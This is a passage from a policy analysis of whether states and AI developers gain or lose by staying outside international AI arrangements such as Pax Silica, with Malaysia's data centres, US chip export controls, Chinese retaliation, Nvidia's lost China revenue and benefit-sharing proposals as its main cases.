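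Their own financial model suggests that much of this gap has little to do with membership. A year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Slow permits and grid connections cause much of the delay, and a government can fix both without joining an international arrangement. Australia and South Korea both belonged to Pax Silica in June 2026, but neither had a major AI cluster known to be operating.

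Supporters of a coalition can reply that Pax Silica was only six months old, and that members could agree to approve each other's projects faster, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose. A country with plenty of electricity still needs chips. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs an American site about $178 million, so a slow export licence could be expensive too. But joining Pax Silica would not necessarily spare Malaysia that delay, since Singapore is a member and its companies still need licences.

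### Outsiders lose influence over the rules

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) worry that most countries will depend on foreign AI systems while having "little influence" over how companies develop them. They want low- and middle-income countries to take part in AI governance generally, not only in talks about aid. The argument assumes that AI rules will affect everyone and that the people who write them tend to overlook needs they do not share. For example, a health ministry in a poor country may care most whether a model gives accurate medical advice in local languages, which richer governments might never test.

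Joining may not bring much influence, however. One vote among 150 rarely decides anything, and the United States and China hold their most important talks without other countries. A large body that needs everyone's consent may also agree on very little. Small states can gain some influence by voting together, but they also need enough staff to take part. A ministry with three AI specialists cannot follow UN negotiations, WAICO meetings and testing workshops at once.

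Another argument for joining is fairness. If a model built in California could harm people in Ghana, Ghanaians have a reasonable claim to be heard, even if other governments outvote theirs.

### Outsiders lose little because commitments are weak

Barrett's work on environmental treaties supports the view that outsiders lose almost nothing when an agreement asks little of its members and has no penalties. Pax Silica's declaration and WAICO fit this description so far, but American chip controls and the EU AI Act do not, because both have legal force.

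Weak agreements can become stronger, as the Montreal Protocol did, and latecomers then have to accept terms that others wrote. A government can answer that it will join when there is more to gain. Italy joined Pax Silica seven months after its launch and faced no known penalty for waiting. Waiting is riskier if members might stop admitting new countries or demand more from them.

### Joining costs more than staying out

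Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepts some American conditions but rejects others. He told parliament on 1 December that chips American companies make in Malaysia could go only to the United States, but he would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). These conditions cover manufacturing and are separate from the licences for data centre chips. Anwar's reasoning depends on Malaysia gaining more from having both groups of investors than from moving closer to one side.

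Malaysia does not require data centres to reveal their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. American licensing requires data centres to know much more about their customers. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects of the American requirements. If each project hired three compliance officers at $50,000 a year, both invented figures, the total would be about $17.6 million a year. Costs like these would be small for the industry but harder for its smallest operators to bear.

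Inspections can be a reason not to join. Inspectors may see customers' confidential information, and some governments dislike having foreign officials examine companies on their territory. For the United States or China, inspections could also expose military work, which would be far more serious. Singapore has nonetheless offered to facilitate American checks of its data centres.

People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. A partner at that limit would have to replace almost half its business if it lost all its Chinese customers.

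The effect on Malaysia's economy as a whole would probably be modest. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that in CIMB Bank's worst case, economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. That case assumes six months of disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. A permanent loss of Chinese customers could cost more.

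Malaysian companies face these costs even if Malaysia stays outside Pax Silica, because the November licensing rule still applies to them. Only additional checks or restrictions would count as a cost of joining. A government that stays out has more freedom to refuse those additions, as Anwar is trying to do.

### Chinese retaliation

China could also punish a state for joining an American arrangement. In Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, two business consultants point to earlier disputes, none of them about AI chips, in which companies suffered for their governments' decisions. South Korean companies faced repercussions after their government allowed an American missile defence system into the country, Australian companies after Canberra questioned the origins of COVID-19, and Japanese companies after their prime minister spoke about Taiwan.

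A closer example is Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. In October 2025 China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations after the Dutch government intervened in its management, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The block showed how quickly China can disrupt a supply chain, though it was not clearly a punishment for following American policy, since the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

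Companies may face legal risks too. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei chips could violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If China enforced this widely, a data centre might have to break either American or Chinese rules.

After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Both ministries directed their criticism at Washington, and China is not known to have punished Singapore or Malaysia for cooperating with the United States.

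China has so far offered Southeast Asia incentives. *US chip curbs cloud Southeast Asia's AI ambitions as China-ASEAN ties deepen*, a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, describes an upgraded trade agreement with the regional group ASEAN and 100 full scholarships at a new digital academy. These may strengthen relations but do not replace Nvidia's chips.

Even unlikely retaliation can outweigh the benefits of joining. If joining would bring a country $100 million a year and retaliation would cost it $1 billion, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10%.

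### Exclusion harms the excluding states

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes an American camp that wants to spread US technology widely. It argues that export controls cost American companies sales, help foreign competitors grow and damage diplomatic relations. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, called the controls, especially those on models, a "losing recipe" for keeping America's lead. Supporters also point to commercial satellites, where American controls may have helped rival industries grow. Saudi Arabia, which has faced restrictions on buying American chips, has invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu.

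Nvidia's accounts show an immediate loss. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for that market. In the quarter ending that month, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship H20s that would have brought in $2.5 billion of revenue. The two figures can't be added to give lost profit, because the second is revenue. Computer Weekly reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company would otherwise have had about $8 billion of H20 orders. She expected the Chinese market for AI chips to grow to nearly $50 billion.

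The company has grown quickly despite these losses. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. At that rate its annual revenue would be about $463 billion, and a $50 billion Chinese market would equal about 11% of that. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports that Nvidia expects $130 billion in the next quarter, without any data centre compute revenue from China.

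Nvidia may have lost revenue despite this growth, because it might otherwise have grown even faster. If its suppliers were already making as many chips as they could, Nvidia could sell the chips that China did not buy to American customers and lose little. If the suppliers had spare capacity, Nvidia could have supplied both markets, so it lost the sales to China.

American law may not explain all the missing revenue either, since China can buy some of Nvidia's chips under licence. Slow licensing or weak Chinese demand could also explain why Nvidia expects no sales there.

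Chinese competitors appear to have benefited. Shares in the chip designer Cambricon rose 15.7% on 28 August 2025, the day Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's warning that it might be "foreclosed" from competing in China, but this is weak evidence because other news could have moved the share price.

Supporters of strict controls can accept that companies lose money. Winter-Levy explains that they want to preserve America's lead and keep more countries from joining a dangerous race to build powerful AI. They also doubt that China can replace American suppliers while it is short of chips itself. The diplomatic damage has also been limited so far. Malaysia's second finance minister said his country would comply with the November rule, and Singapore offered to help with checks. But this cooperation may partly reflect a lack of alternatives, and could weaken if China had more chips to sell.

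### Sovereignty

The United States generally objects to international control of AI. In September 2025 Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen in November 2026, though not consistently.

The case against joining is that elected national governments should decide how to regulate AI, and that an international body could slow American companies and give rivals a say over them. But Washington applies its own chip rules in Malaysia, whose voters have no say over American policy. A defender could reply that countries may buy other chips if they dislike American conditions, but that reply is weak while good alternatives are scarce.

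China presents its case as one of "digital sovereignty". Stanciuc reports that a Chinese position paper submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026 said every country has the right to choose how it develops digital technology. This right does not clearly oblige one country to sell chips to another, since the seller is sovereign too. The right is a better argument against American control over whom a Malaysian data centre may serve. But China's own warning to companies that follow American restrictions on Huawei could also limit those companies' freedom to choose.

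Both arguments could justify refusing foreign inspections. Washington and Beijing would therefore find a binding compute treaty difficult for similar reasons, even though they disagree about export controls.

Southeast Asian governments want to make their own decisions without having to side with the United States or China. On 16 November 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, welcomed China's proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation with ASEAN, according to The Straits Times' *Strong bonds between China, ASEAN show way forward amid global uncertainty*. The next day, he offered to facilitate American checks. China and ASEAN traded more than $1 trillion of goods and services in 2025, so the region has good reason to avoid choosing sides.

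Greg Poling, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Okun and Viterale that the burden of complying would grow until countries were "forced to make a decision". He said the United States was telling companies to choose between American chips and Chinese customers. The current rule is less strict, because it lets data centres serve some Chinese customers without the separate remote-access licence. If Congress removed that option, working with both powers would become much harder.

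### How the positions apply

The table gives a judgement about each case. The major power is a country such as China outside an American arrangement, the data centre state is a country like Malaysia outside Pax Silica, and the developer is a company such as Meta outside the EU Code.

| Position | Major power | Data centre state | Low-income state | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses technology | Strong for training leading models | Strong only if membership brings chips | Weak while electricity and skilled staff are scarcer than AI access | Weak; the Code supplies no chips |
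| Loses influence | Weak; it can negotiate directly or found its own body | Moderate; it may have to follow rules it did not write | Strong; it has few other ways to be heard | Moderate; it misses taskforce discussions |
| Loses little | True of declarations, but not of chip controls | Largely true of Pax Silica so far | Largely true; published test methods are free | Partly true; the AI Act applies anyway |
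| Pays more to join | Strong if joining brings inspections | Strong if it must give up Chinese customers | Depends on staffing needs and Chinese finance | Moderate; it may have to disclose more or use outside testers |
| Harms those who exclude it | Strong; sellers lose a large market | Moderate; companies lose sites and customers | Weak commercially, though diplomatic damage is possible | Weak; it can still sell in Europe if it follows the Act |

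A low-income state may have good reason to join a body that gives it a voice and requires little work. The same body would be less useful to Malaysia, which needs customers and chips more than another forum.

### Benefit-sharing

Members can also attract outsiders with rewards. Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to give more countries access to AI's economic and social benefits. They describe three ways of doing this:

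- sharing what developers need to build AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people
- giving access to finished models through applications, programming interfaces or open models
- sharing money from AI companies' profits or from taxes

A reward changes a state's decision to join only if members withhold it from outsiders. Suppose a state is $5 million a year better off outside an arrangement. Members then offer it computing time worth $10 million a year, of which it could get $3 million worth elsewhere. The offer adds $7 million a year to the cost of staying out, so the state would now be $2 million a year better off joining. If members gave the same computing time to every poor country, whether or not it joined, the state would be richer but still better off outside.

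That condition also means the reward could be used to coerce, which is one of five difficulties that Dennis and colleagues list. The other four are that markets may spread the benefits anyway, powerful countries and companies may not agree to share, wider access may increase dangers, and national rivalry may limit what leading states offer. Coercion is a greater danger when the reward is continuing access to a model, because the provider can threaten to end it. Money that a government has already spent on power lines is much harder to take back.

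It is unclear who would pay, and Dennis and colleagues leave open how much responsibility each country or company should bear. A modest programme would be affordable. Giving 50 countries $10 million each per year would cost $500 million, less than 0.1% of the roughly $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues say America's biggest technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026. Persuading these companies or their governments to contribute would probably be harder than finding the money. Sponsors must also keep paying for a reward that works, but a successful threat may never have to be carried out.

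Benefit-sharing would probably influence low-income states most, especially if it paid for electricity and internet access as well as AI. Malaysia wants to host chips and sell computing services, so free foreign cloud computing would do little for it. China would want far more chips than the United States would willingly share. A leading developer is more likely to pay for such a programme than to receive its benefits, so the programme would give it little reason to join.

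### Disagreements about facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of the dispute. Chinese reactions over the next few years will show how risky it is to cooperate with American controls, and Huawei's exports will show whether other countries have a serious alternative to Nvidia. Winter-Levy found that supporters of strict controls often expect dramatic AI advances soon, while supporters of wider exports tend to expect slower change. Some people would probably switch sides if their forecasts proved wrong.

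Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose selling a country 10,000 chips would raise its income by $100 million a year and carry a 5% risk that some of the chips would reach a hostile army. The country's development minister might accept that risk, while an American security official might not. The minister might also ask why Americans should decide, and the official might answer that Americans would be among those in danger.

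The licence requirement for Malaysia involves both kinds of disagreement. Better data on smuggling could show whether the risk of diversion is higher there than in Poland, but not how much extra risk would justify making honest Malaysian companies apply for licences that Polish companies do not need.
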